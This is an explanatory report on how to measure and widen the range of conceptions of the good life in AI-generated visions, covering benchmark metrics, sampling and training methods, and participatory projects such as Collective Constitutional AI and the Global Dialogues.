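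Judges can also count too many texts as matching. In Mundada and colleagues' check of 100 pairs of texts, the language model agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time. Most of its errors came from matching subtly different opinions on the same subject. The researchers argue that comparisons between models remain sound because the judge overcounts matches for all of them. That may not hold if some models write more vaguely than others, since vague text is easier to match to many opinions. A judge might count a vision that praises "spirituality" as covering both Buddhism and Islam.

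Models also make mistakes when counting viewpoints directly. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) expands each opinion into several versions with different wording, and leading models tended to overestimate how many viewpoints there were. A model judging a slate could therefore mistakenly count the orbital colony and the small farm as two conceptions of the good. If it shares the secular lean of the model that wrote the slate, it may also fail to flag that devotion is missing. Models are safer as a first filter, with people checking a sample of their judgments, especially for traditions that models describe badly.

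### Views missing from the reference set

A perfect coverage score means only that a slate includes everything in the reference set. OvertonBench's reference set came from English speakers in the United States, and PluralEval's came from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend naming the population behind a reference set and recording who judged each view reasonable. Suppose a slate includes all eight conceptions found in a survey of Americans. If interviews in Ecuador, Senegal, Thailand and Jordan then add four conceptions to the reference set that the slate lacks, the same slate's coverage falls from 100 to 67 percent.

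Even a survey of the right population will miss rare views. The chance that none of 100 randomly chosen people holds a view shared by 1 percent of the population is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and they estimate what they have missed from what they have seen only once or twice. Wright and colleagues use one such estimate for claims. If *n* is the number of observations, *f*₁ the number of types seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, then:

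Completeness = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Suppose 100 people each describe one conception of the good. Eight conceptions are common, six come up twice and twelve come up once, which makes 26 in all. The formula gives:

Completeness = 1 − (12 / 100) × (99 × 12) / (99 × 12 + 2 × 6) ≈ 0.88

About 12 percent of the population probably holds a conception that no one in the sample described. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates that there are at least *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 12 such conceptions. If so, a slate of all 26 known conceptions would cover at most 26 of 38, or 68 percent.

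Both estimates assume a random sample, so they can't detect the views of people the survey couldn't reach. They also depend on careful sorting. If a researcher counts every rewording as a new conception, *f*₁ rises and the survey looks much less complete than it is. Wright and colleagues warn that equal numbers of answers from two sources can capture different proportions of each source's full range, so they trim the larger samples until the estimated completeness is about the same.

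### When the score becomes the goal

Any of these scores becomes less informative once someone writes slates to raise it. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's square, for example, average distance is highest when all the points are in the corners. Someone compiling a slate to maximize average distance might choose a theocracy, a hive mind, a wilderness without technology and a permanent simulation, and leave out the moderate lives that most people want.

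Coverage is harder to inflate, but vague entries can inflate it, as can long entries that give every tradition a sentence. Validity has the opposite problem, because the safest way to match the reference set is to repeat its most common view. Developers who train models on these scores face the same difficulty on a larger scale. It helps to use several scores together and to test the finished slate on people whose views were not used in writing it.

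### A protocol for slates of the good life

None of these benchmarks used descriptions of flourishing societies, but their methods could be combined to test them:

1. Choose the population and the purpose of the slate, and decide what counts as a reasonable view before generating any visions.
2. Ask people in their own languages what makes a life go well, what makes it go badly and what they would give up for a good one. Keep interviewing until the estimated completeness is high, and report it for each community separately.
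3. Add conceptions from historical texts and minority traditions that the interviews missed, but label them so that nobody mistakes them for survey results.
4. Have participants vote on one another's statements, and use the votes to group the statements into conceptions. Ask people who hold each conception whether the grouping makes sense.
5. Generate many slates with the same request, then assemble human slates of the same size from visions by people outside the reference sample.
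6. Hide who wrote each slate. Ask people who hold each conception whether any entry represents it, including its reasons and costs, and whether they would recognize it as their own.
7. Report the effective number, coverage and validity for the AI-generated and human slates, along with the names of the missing conceptions.
8. After any revision, repeat the test with new participants.

The human slates in step 5 serve as a baseline, since ten visions can't include every conception. A model that covers four of 20 conceptions is doing nearly as well as people if ten people typically cover five, but badly if they typically cover nine.

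Collecting the views would cost the most. OvertonBench needed more than a thousand people for 60 questions in one language, although its participants also rated eight models. A small organization could start with one city and a few dozen long interviews, provided it didn't present the results as humanity's views.

The names of the omitted conceptions in step 7 matter as much as the numbers. For example, two slates could each cover three of eight conceptions and get the same score, even though one leaves out every religious view and the other every secular one. A reader who saw the lists of omissions would know what to add to each.

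## Can prompting, sampling or training widen the range?

A user who knows which views of flourishing are missing from a model's answers can ask for them by name, though the model may caricature them. Technical remedies try to bring out missing views without anyone having to name them. They range from changing a setting to retraining a model on the choices of thousands of people.

### Changing the request

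Raising the temperature is one of the weakest remedies, though the easiest. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that simulated survey answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok had almost the same averages and spread at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A model can describe the same vision of individual choice in many different ways.

In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers, perhaps five, each with its estimated probability, instead of a single answer. A stricter version accepts only answers with a probability below 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method alongside their account of typicality bias, reason that post-training pushes a model toward the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke," that response is a stock joke, but for a request for several jokes with their probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, ideally close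 to the spread that the base model learned. The probabilities describe texts, so "5 percent" beside a vision of monastic life doesn't estimate how many people want that life.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. For poems by Tulu 3 after DPO, it raised the variety score from 10.8 percent to about 30 percent, which is two thirds of the base model's score. When asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote stories with different plots, about a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

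Part of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. When human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83 and those requested in a list scored 2.93. Also asking for probabilities raised the score only to 3.01. For stories, the list made almost no difference (2.76 compared with 2.74), but adding probabilities brought the score to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no advantage over a plain list on simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o's first 20 answers covered 67 percent of the possibilities when the request was for a list, and 62 percent when it also asked for probabilities. A user who asks for ten visions in one reply may already get some of the benefit.

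### New kinds of answer, or new words?

None of these tests concerned conceptions of the good. The closest evidence on whether such prompts add new ideas comes from schoolwork. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and comments on pupils' essays written by six models with 1,477 problems from a school curriculum and comments by 61 teachers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are fairly recent but no longer the latest. The researchers also sorted the maths problems by what a pupil has to do, such as calculate an answer or find the mistake in someone's reasoning.

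Verbalized Sampling made Gemini's maths problems about as varied as human-written ones, as measured by embeddings. Their average similarity fell from 0.54 to 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the human-written problems. The kinds of problem changed much less. Across the models, Verbalized Sampling and a similar prompt that asked for "diverse instructional values" reduced the share of calculation problems from 81 to 64 percent, about halfway to the curriculum's 49 percent. Problems about analysing someone's reasoning or connecting two representations remained almost as rare as before. The vocabulary of problems about interpretation grew by 91 percent, although few problems were of that kind.

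The curriculum is a demanding standard because its problems were presumably planned as a set. Still, a set of AI-generated visions could easily change in the same way. It might gain new settings, a richer vocabulary and a few more visions about family, but still omit *buen vivir* and release from craving.

Brainstorming before answering had a similar limit in the climate test by Peter and colleagues, where it added variety without bringing back alternative economic systems. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that specific briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

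Persona prompts can change the values in an answer if the model can still express the values requested. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. At first, the models could still answer from either side when told to. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction.

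The models had also become unable to tell which option expressed the opposing view, and most of these failures weren't refusals. A little further training in recognizing both sides raised the Llama models' ability to follow either instruction from near zero to more than 90 percent, and their usual preference largely remained. This quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. The researchers deliberately made the original training more one-sided than a real assistant's, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than how often it does.

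### Turning to other models

Davey and colleagues found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's, so pooling several companies' models adds limited variety. Base models are a more promising source of it. For example, someone could give one the opening of an essay collection by people of many backgrounds and let it write the next essay.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared small base models and assistants on 22 tasks that each had many correct answers, using software to check 100 responses per task. Given only a description of the task, the base models gave an average of 5.8 different correct answers and the assistants 11.7, because most of the base models' answers were invalid. With three examples added, the base models gave 44.2 and the assistants 20.7. Someone who wanted visions of flourishing from a base model would therefore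 have to supply good examples, which would influence the results. Many companies also restrict access to their base models.

Even a base model's output can be less varied than its training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports one comparison in which the proportion of distinct two-word sequences was 0.71 in the training text and 0.57 in text sampled from the model. This measures wording, so it can't show which ideas were lost.

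Regional or specialized models would help if they had a different outlook. The Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' tests did not, and the evidence from ClimateGPT comes from a single model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine specialized models in one system. The researchers trained several small models, each on texts that represented a community or perspective. When a question has several reasonable answers, each small model writes a comment, and a large model combines the comments into one reply.

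Using communities' texts can add real conceptions of flourishing if the texts contain them. The method's designers acknowledge that such texts may be hard to collect on a large scale and that people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge. The large model can also obscure disagreements when it summarizes.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to list several views without being asked. The model answers the same question several times, and the training makes the better answers in each group more likely. An answer's score has three parts:

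- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of a list of reference views that the answer matches;
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of its own views that are distinct;
- up to 0.2 points for following a set format.

To calculate coverage, a program compares embeddings and pairs each view in the answer with at most one reference view. Without this rule, one vague sentence about "respecting everyone's values" could count as several views. When the researchers left out the uniqueness points, the model's answers kept getting longer, which raised coverage without adding much that was new. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage made the model match fewer of the reference views.

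The table compares a small trained model with other systems on two tests. The first estimates how well answers express the reference views, out of 100. The second, adapted from OvertonBench, uses a Gemini model as the judge and scores coverage from 0 to 1.

| System | Reference views | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after the new training, not asked | 47.2 | 0.428 |
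| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training clearly helped the small model, but its lead over GPT-5.4 disappeared on the second test. One likely reason is that the reference views in the first test resembled the training data. A ChatGPT model wrote the original collection of these views and people then checked it, though Fu and colleagues call the views human. A model trained this way learns to cover the views that another model generated as ones people might hold.

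The training adds views as well as wording, but each view is a named perspective with a short explanation, such as one sentence on a duty to one's parents. A reader would learn that the duty exists, but not how a life organized around it differs from their own.

### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning, a method proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, trains a model on more than 40 existing data sources, many of which record how individual people answered. Each training example starts with a description of a task, followed by many answers in random order. Suppose the description is "what people say makes life go well" and the answers come from a hundred villagers. Because the order is random, the model predicts the first answer best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is. As it processes more answers, it can adjust its predictions to the group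 or person giving them. Ordinary post-training usually presents one good answer to each request, which does less to preserve the probability of other answers.

On the 22 tasks, the tuned models gave an average of 36.7 different correct answers from a description alone, about three times as many as the ordinary assistants. They also matched public opinion more closely. On survey questions from many countries, the tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 had a divergence of 0.077 from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the ordinary assistant.

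These results give more reason to expect new views than a higher embedding distance would, because the test measures which opinions a model expresses and how often. But choosing among survey options is much easier than writing a vision. Human judges found that the tuned Gemma gave more answers that were both usable and distinct than the base model did on one set of open-ended prompts, and about as many on another. The tuned models were small and generally worse than ordinary assistants at standard tasks.

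### Giving raters something to choose between

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people can't express a preference for an answer they never see. Better raters can't solve this problem in preference training. For example, some people who are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, a devout rater has to choose a secular reply, and the model learns nothing about the rater's faith.

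The researchers first checked whether people's preferences differ by showing everyday requests to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, people chose among replies that expressed different values on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Preferences varied widely within every country. But English replies from 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

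Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. In practice, a short instruction is enough: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The table shows how often at least one of the four replies expressed each neglected value.

| Value | Four separate samples | Four replies written together |
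|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

A rough calculation shows the size of the first gain. If every separate reply had the same chance *p* of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, so *p* is about 4 percent. At that rate, it would take about 23 separate replies to have a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional reply.

Having one model write its candidate replies together also made the values learnable. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models to favour each of the four ends of the two axes. When the candidates were sampled separately, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When one model wrote the candidates together, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o was both the rater and the judge, so the experiment tested whether the candidates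 contained the right differences but did not measure whether real people liked the results.

For the public Community Alignment dataset, the researchers then hired 3,603 people in the same five countries, who made 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. Collecting such data is the most expensive of these remedies, and this dataset covers only five countries.

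This result looks more encouraging than Tan and colleagues' finding that a similar prompt barely changed how often the rarest kinds of maths problem appeared. One explanation is that "diverse values" fairly directly suggests differences such as faith and secularism, whereas "diverse instructional values" gives little indication of which kinds of problem to write. The test was also easier to pass, since a set needed only one reply from the neglected end of a broad axis. A request for visions would probably work better if it named the disagreement, for example by asking for societies that differ on whether people may leave the faith or community they were born into.

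### Choosing how often each view appears

A dataset can contain minority preferences and still produce a model that ignores them, because training for the highest average reward favours the majority. Dierking and colleagues propose giving the model a target share for each view. In theory, the best compromise between the reward and the target is:

New share ∝ (share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

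Here α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which enforces it fully. The formula changes how often each view appears, but the wording within each view stays as ordinary training left it. The table applies the formula to the invented shares from the earlier typicality bias example, with a target of 25 percent for each view.

| Conception | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 80% | 60% | 33% |
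| Duty to family | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| Religious devotion | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| *Buen vivir* | 0.08% | 2% | 16% |

The chance that 20 answers all miss *buen vivir* falls from 98 percent to 68 percent, then to 3 percent. So far, the researchers have tried a practical version only in two small experiments with one Llama model, where it moved the mix of views closer to the target. Someone also has to choose the target, which reopens the dispute between mirroring and coverage.

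### What the model never read

Under the same formula, these methods can't recover a view whose share after ordinary training is zero, because its new share is also zero for every α below 1, however large the target. A real model gives every possible text some tiny probability, but it can't reliably produce an account of a life that its training data never described. Verbalized Sampling can recover a view that the base model learned and the assistant rarely gives, but not what a grandmother taught her family aloud in a language with few written texts, or a way of life that a community passes on through ritual.

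The methods that take more resources have the same gap wherever they depend on existing text. Modular Pluralism needs a collection of writing from each community. In the Community Alignment project, raters in India chose among replies that a model had written, so they could not choose a conception of flourishing that the model lacked. Raters explained 44 percent of their choices in their own words, and those explanations could contain ideas that none of the replies expressed.

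One way to test whether a view is rare in a model's output or absent from the model is to ask for it by name and show the result to people who hold it. If they recognize their reasons and disagreements in it, the model has learned the view, and better sampling may bring it out more often. If they don't, post-training could still be the cause, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, so it is worth trying a base model too. If the base model also produces only clichés, such as drums and a proverb, the model probably needs new text from people who know the way of life being described.

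## What changes when communities write the visions themselves?

If a model can't give a good account of a devout life or of *buen vivir*, people who live that way may be able to supply one. Few projects have collected visions of the good life from communities. Most have asked people how chatbots should behave, so they are more useful for their methods than as a source of finished visions for a slate.

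### Five ways of asking

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write a constitution for a version of Claude. The project came from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Participants voted on short rules, such as "AI should be respectful", on the online platform Polis, and could add their own rules after 30 votes. The researchers turned the most widely accepted rules into a constitution and trained a model on it.

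For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked people to describe their values, write instructions for an ideal AI, and then talk to several models and rate the answers. For STELA (2024), Stevie Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought together members of communities that AI developers rarely consult to discuss chatbots' answers in groups.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used GPT-4 to interview participants about a dilemma each had chosen, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 turned each interview into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to in such a choice. Participants then read AI-written stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The values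 and judgments together form a "moral graph".

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) also runs the Global Dialogues, in which people around the world answer questions about AI and vote on one another's reasons. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, and its *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth, which was about work and wealth.

| Project | Participants | Direct result |
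|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | A constitution and an experimental model |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | A public dataset with 8,011 conversations |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | 85 values joined by 100 judgments of wisdom |
| STELA | Four underrepresented groups in the US | Findings about each group's priorities |
| Global Dialogues, round 8 | 1,041 people in 64 countries | Open data and a report for policymakers |

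None of these projects produced a slate of visions, and only the first trained a model.

### Who gets invited?

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilot tests without this filter had produced too many useless answers. The filter makes sense for writing rules about chatbots, but a set of visions of good lives also needs contributions from people who have no interest in AI.

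PRISM covers many birthplaces but only one language, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 67 percent of participants were under 35, and everyone needed reliable internet access. CIP's index describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe", but the report on the eighth round says that it was not a nationally representative poll. People without a phone or computer would be missing from all of these samples.

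Kirk and colleagues tested how much it matters who is invited. They simulated panels of 100 Americans, let each panel choose its favourite model, and checked how other Americans had rated that model. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but non-white people rated lower. Anyone who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when they compared it with up to three others, which is a good reason to offer people several answers instead of one.

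Some projects work country by country. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on citizens' discussions in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority on AI?* (Boy, 2025) draws on participatory work by the United Nations Development Programme in 16 countries. Local organizers can hold conversations in the language people use at home, which matters when a word such as *ubuntu* has no exact English equivalent.

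### Answers or stories?

The eighth Global Dialogue asked people to choose between two societies in which AI does most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours, and the other guaranteed everyone an income. Fifty-two percent chose the jobs and 39 percent the income. The organizers had described both societies, so people who imagined a third could only say so when explaining their choice.

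Participants' explanations are closer to conceptions of the good than their choices are. Many supporters of guaranteed jobs wrote that work gives life purpose and connects people. Others feared idleness, a point on which participants disagreed sharply. Only 10 percent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75 percent of participants in Indonesia. In a slate that recorded only choices, a life of meaningful work and a life of discipline would appear as the same vision.

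The topic of a question also limits what people can express. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* report on understanding animals found that more than 90 percent of participants at least somewhat believed animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. Someone who believes this might include rivers and animals in a good society, but a question about jobs gives them little reason to mention either.

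An open question doesn't guarantee a rich answer either. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering, and asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. The students described the bad futures easily, often by naming a film such as *The Matrix* or *Terminator*. Their good futures were mostly short and abstract, and the most common theme was ease, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. These good futures resembled the present with better appliances, without the society-wide change that the students imagined in the bad ones.

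Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people are willing to imagine good futures but lack stories about them. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, but only a few could connect a film with a good future. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and, as one student suggested, disaster may be easier to narrate than contentment. The question was also about technology, so students with little to say about robots might still have a lot to say about other ways of living, such as how their grandmothers lived.

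If a human reference set contains only such brief answers, a model can match it with equally thin visions. One remedy is backcasting, in which a group describes a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Vicsek and Pinter recommend it, but the example they cite used AI experts, so it doesn't show that the method helps people who know little about the subject. A simpler approach is to ask for a story about a real person. When participants in the moral graph study couldn't explain a value, GPT-4 asked about a time they had lived by it, or about someone they admired.

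### Letting people write before the model draws

Visitors to an event about ecological futures at the MIT Media Lab in October 2021 worked in pairs. Each partner picked one of 20 subjects, such as oceans or family, and together they described a better future at the intersection of the two. Epstein, Schroeder and Newman gave the 32 visions to an early image model and interviewed ten of the writers several months later (*When happy accidents spark creativity*, 2022).

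Nine of the ten writers could pick out the image made from their own text, although seven said it differed partly or substantially from what they had imagined. The differences were often useful. One person had written about public views of the ocean, and the model produced people on a beach with no ocean, which led the writer to think about the importance of relationships in public spaces. Another noticed hands in a picture of traditional medicine and thought for the first time about the labour behind it.

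In the Japanese museum workshop described earlier, some concerns disappeared as groups discussed successive images. At MIT, people had already written down their visions, so an odd picture could add an idea without replacing the original. Epstein and colleagues had no comparison group without images, and they interviewed only people who still remembered their visions. They suspected that more realistic image models would produce fewer helpful surprises.

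Epstein and colleagues' participants wanted different things, from a return to traditional medicine to futuristic space suits. But the researchers criticize their own request for a "utopia" because it assumes that a good future must differ from the present and improve on it. They point out that many Indigenous people value a lasting balance with the rest of nature. A request for "visions of 2100" has the same problem, since someone may mainly want their grandchildren to live as their own grandparents did.

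### Who condenses the material?

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275. The researchers then ranked these by group-aware consensus. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was:

Consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

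Suppose that one group contains two thirds of the participants and another contains the rest. If 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller group accept a rule, its score is 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67. This is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the rule would fail even though about 87 percent of all participants accept it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Compared with a simple majority vote, the formula better protects the smaller group from rules it dislikes, but it doesn't help a rule that only a minority wants. If 20 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.04 and has no chance of being chosen. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that everyone shares, but it's a bad way to fill a slate, because it removes the views that make the entries different. Generative social choice at least lets a large enough minority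 have its own statement.

The cut-off was also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements. One participant's statement that AI "should help communities flourish together" became the last part of a rule that also favours the common good and peaceful dialogue. The model had to decide what flourishing together means and what to do when it conflicts with peaceful dialogue.

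The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, on all nine dimensions tested, and performed about equally well in mathematics and language. But its answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, after the public had asked for impartiality. People may want an impartial chatbot and still hold strong views about how to live, so a constitution for chatbots is a poor substitute for a collection of those views. The experiment did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this.

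### When a model does the summarizing

When a model summarizes what people say, it can erase the differences that participation was meant to preserve. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude then assigned each person's main hope to one of nine categories, none of which is about religion. "Time freedom", for example, includes time for family, hobbies, travel and rest, so a daughter who wants to fulfil her duty to her parents could end up in the same category as someone who wants more holidays.

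Anthropic concludes that people's hopes came mostly from a few basic desires, while their concerns were more varied. This resembles what Vicsek and Pinter found, but the method may have contributed to the difference, since each interview could count toward several concerns but only one hope. The interviewer also asked what people wanted from AI, which is a narrower question than what makes a life good.

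The moral graph preserves more detail, but GPT-4 still wrote the cards and the stories about becoming wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast rules with the values they want to collect. They list the rule to follow a religious leader's word beside a participant's value of helping someone find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many believers would see a large difference between the two, because they regard God's word as a command, not as advice from a wise friend. An interview designed to turn slogans into personal values may therefore leave out obedience, which some people regard as the most important part of a good life.

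About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value had a fair place in the graph, but all the participants were American. They had approved their own cards, which is a useful safeguard, though people may approve a fluent paraphrase without noticing what it leaves out. Participants were also just as likely to endorse values from other dilemmas as values from their own. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalize, but it could also mean that the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any situation.

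One clear advantage of the graph over a simple vote is that relevant experience can count for more than the number of supporters. When people judge one value wiser than another, their judgment gets more weight if the other value has itself won comparisons. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. A ranking from less wise to wiser suits someone looking for the best answer, but a slate needs conceptions that people can respect without agreeing on an order.

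### Who owns a vision?

The Collective Intelligence Project promises in its *Global Dialogues Challenge* that the Global Dialogues data will always be open for anyone to build on. Outsiders can therefore check the organizers' conclusions, but any company can also train AI on participants' answers, including for purposes the participants would reject.

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected some 300 hours of speech in the Māori language from about 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software and refused to hand them over to large technology companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which Te Hiku looks after the data for the community and permits uses that benefit Māori people. This is an example of data sovereignty, a community's authority over information from or about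 it.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, comes closer to a collection of visions. It grew out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi with participants from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. The paper combines guidelines with essays, stories and artworks, and its contributors decline to present a single Indigenous view. Unlike a merged statement, this format lets readers see who is speaking and from which tradition.

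Organizers should ask contributors separately for consent to include their writing in a slate and for consent to train a model on it. An editor can delete an entry from a slate in minutes, but removing a text's influence from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining the model. Some knowledge may also belong to a group. A person might be willing to publish details of a ceremony that their community considers private, so organizers may need permission from both. But if community permission is required, leaders could withhold it to suppress a member's criticism.

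### Power, spokespeople, labour and cost

The instructions for Collective Constitutional AI told people they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They played a small part. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability from the public exercise to Claude's constitution, but kept its own constitution as the basis. *Democracy and AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), says of AI oversight in general that "usable leverage remains limited". One response is to turn people's answers into tests. Agnew, CIP's research director, describes using the Global Dialogues to check whether models correctly predict the views of different groups. Companies can ignore such tests, though. Control of a slate is easier to share, because its organizers can promise each community the final say over its own entry without any AI company's cooperation.

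Giving a community the final say can still silence people within it. If a village council approves the entry on *buen vivir*, the entry may leave out women who object to the council's rules. Organizers can interview people separately, ask what members disagree about, and print a dissenting version if the disagreement is serious. But people sometimes discover what they think by arguing with neighbours, so it makes sense to follow the private interviews with a group discussion.

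Fair pay is another concern. PRISM paid £9 an hour, but Kirk and colleagues call participation "thin" when the people who supply feedback don't share in the profits. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 46 percent of people said AI's benefits should be shared because it is built on shared human knowledge, while only 13 percent said they should be shared because companies had trained it on personal data without consent. The shared-knowledge argument supports sharing the profits widely, but it can conflict with data sovereignty, since a community may deny that its knowledge belongs to everyone. Organizers can pay people for their time and let them decide separately what others may do with their stories.

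Participation is often slow and expensive, and Agnew argues that it has to become fast and easy. But more depth doesn't always require more total time from participants. PRISM's 1,500 participants would have spent about 1,750 hours, at an average of 70 minutes each, for roughly £16,000 in pay. A hundred two-hour interviews would take 200 hours. Interviewers, translators and return visits would add considerably to the cost, but a slate of ten entries doesn't need thousands of participants unless it is also meant to show how common each view is.

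### From an interview to a slate

Suppose an interviewer asks Rosa, an invented farmer in the Ecuadorian highlands, about a time when her village lived well. She answers in Kichwa:

> The year the water channel broke, every house but my cousin's sent someone to dig. He sent money, and for a month nobody greeted him. Now no one waters twice until the last field has had its turn, and that is living well. But the women dug too, and only the men vote on the water.

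Her answer contains a reason, a cost and a dispute, all of which a good entry needs. She could lose some or all of it at every stage:

| Stage | What could happen | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The water committee picks the interviewees and chooses only men | Nothing |
| Question | A form asks whether she prefers a guaranteed job or income | "Job" |
| Translation | *Minga*, the shared work that every household owes, becomes "volunteering" | A kind act in place of a duty |
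| Sorting | A model assigns her answer to one category | "Community" |
| Selection | Organizers keep only statements that most people accept | Nothing |
| Merging | An editor combines her answer with others about parks and good neighbours | "People live in harmony with nature and each other" |
| Final draft | A model expands that sentence into a vision of 2100 | A cheerful village with no quarrels |

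Views lost at invitation or selection are lost entirely, but a careful organizer could spot the loss by checking who took part and which views the slate omits. Losses in translation and merging are harder to spot because the slate would still appear to include *buen vivir*. An automatic judge might count it as covered even though the duty to dig and the women's complaint were gone.

To prevent this, the organizers could keep Rosa's original words with every later version and read the final entry back to her in Kichwa. She might reject the word "harmony" because her story is about a quarrel. She might also ask them to leave out her cousin, which they could do without losing the rule that money can't replace a household's work. If the committee objected to her remark about voting, the organizers could print its objection next to her remark.
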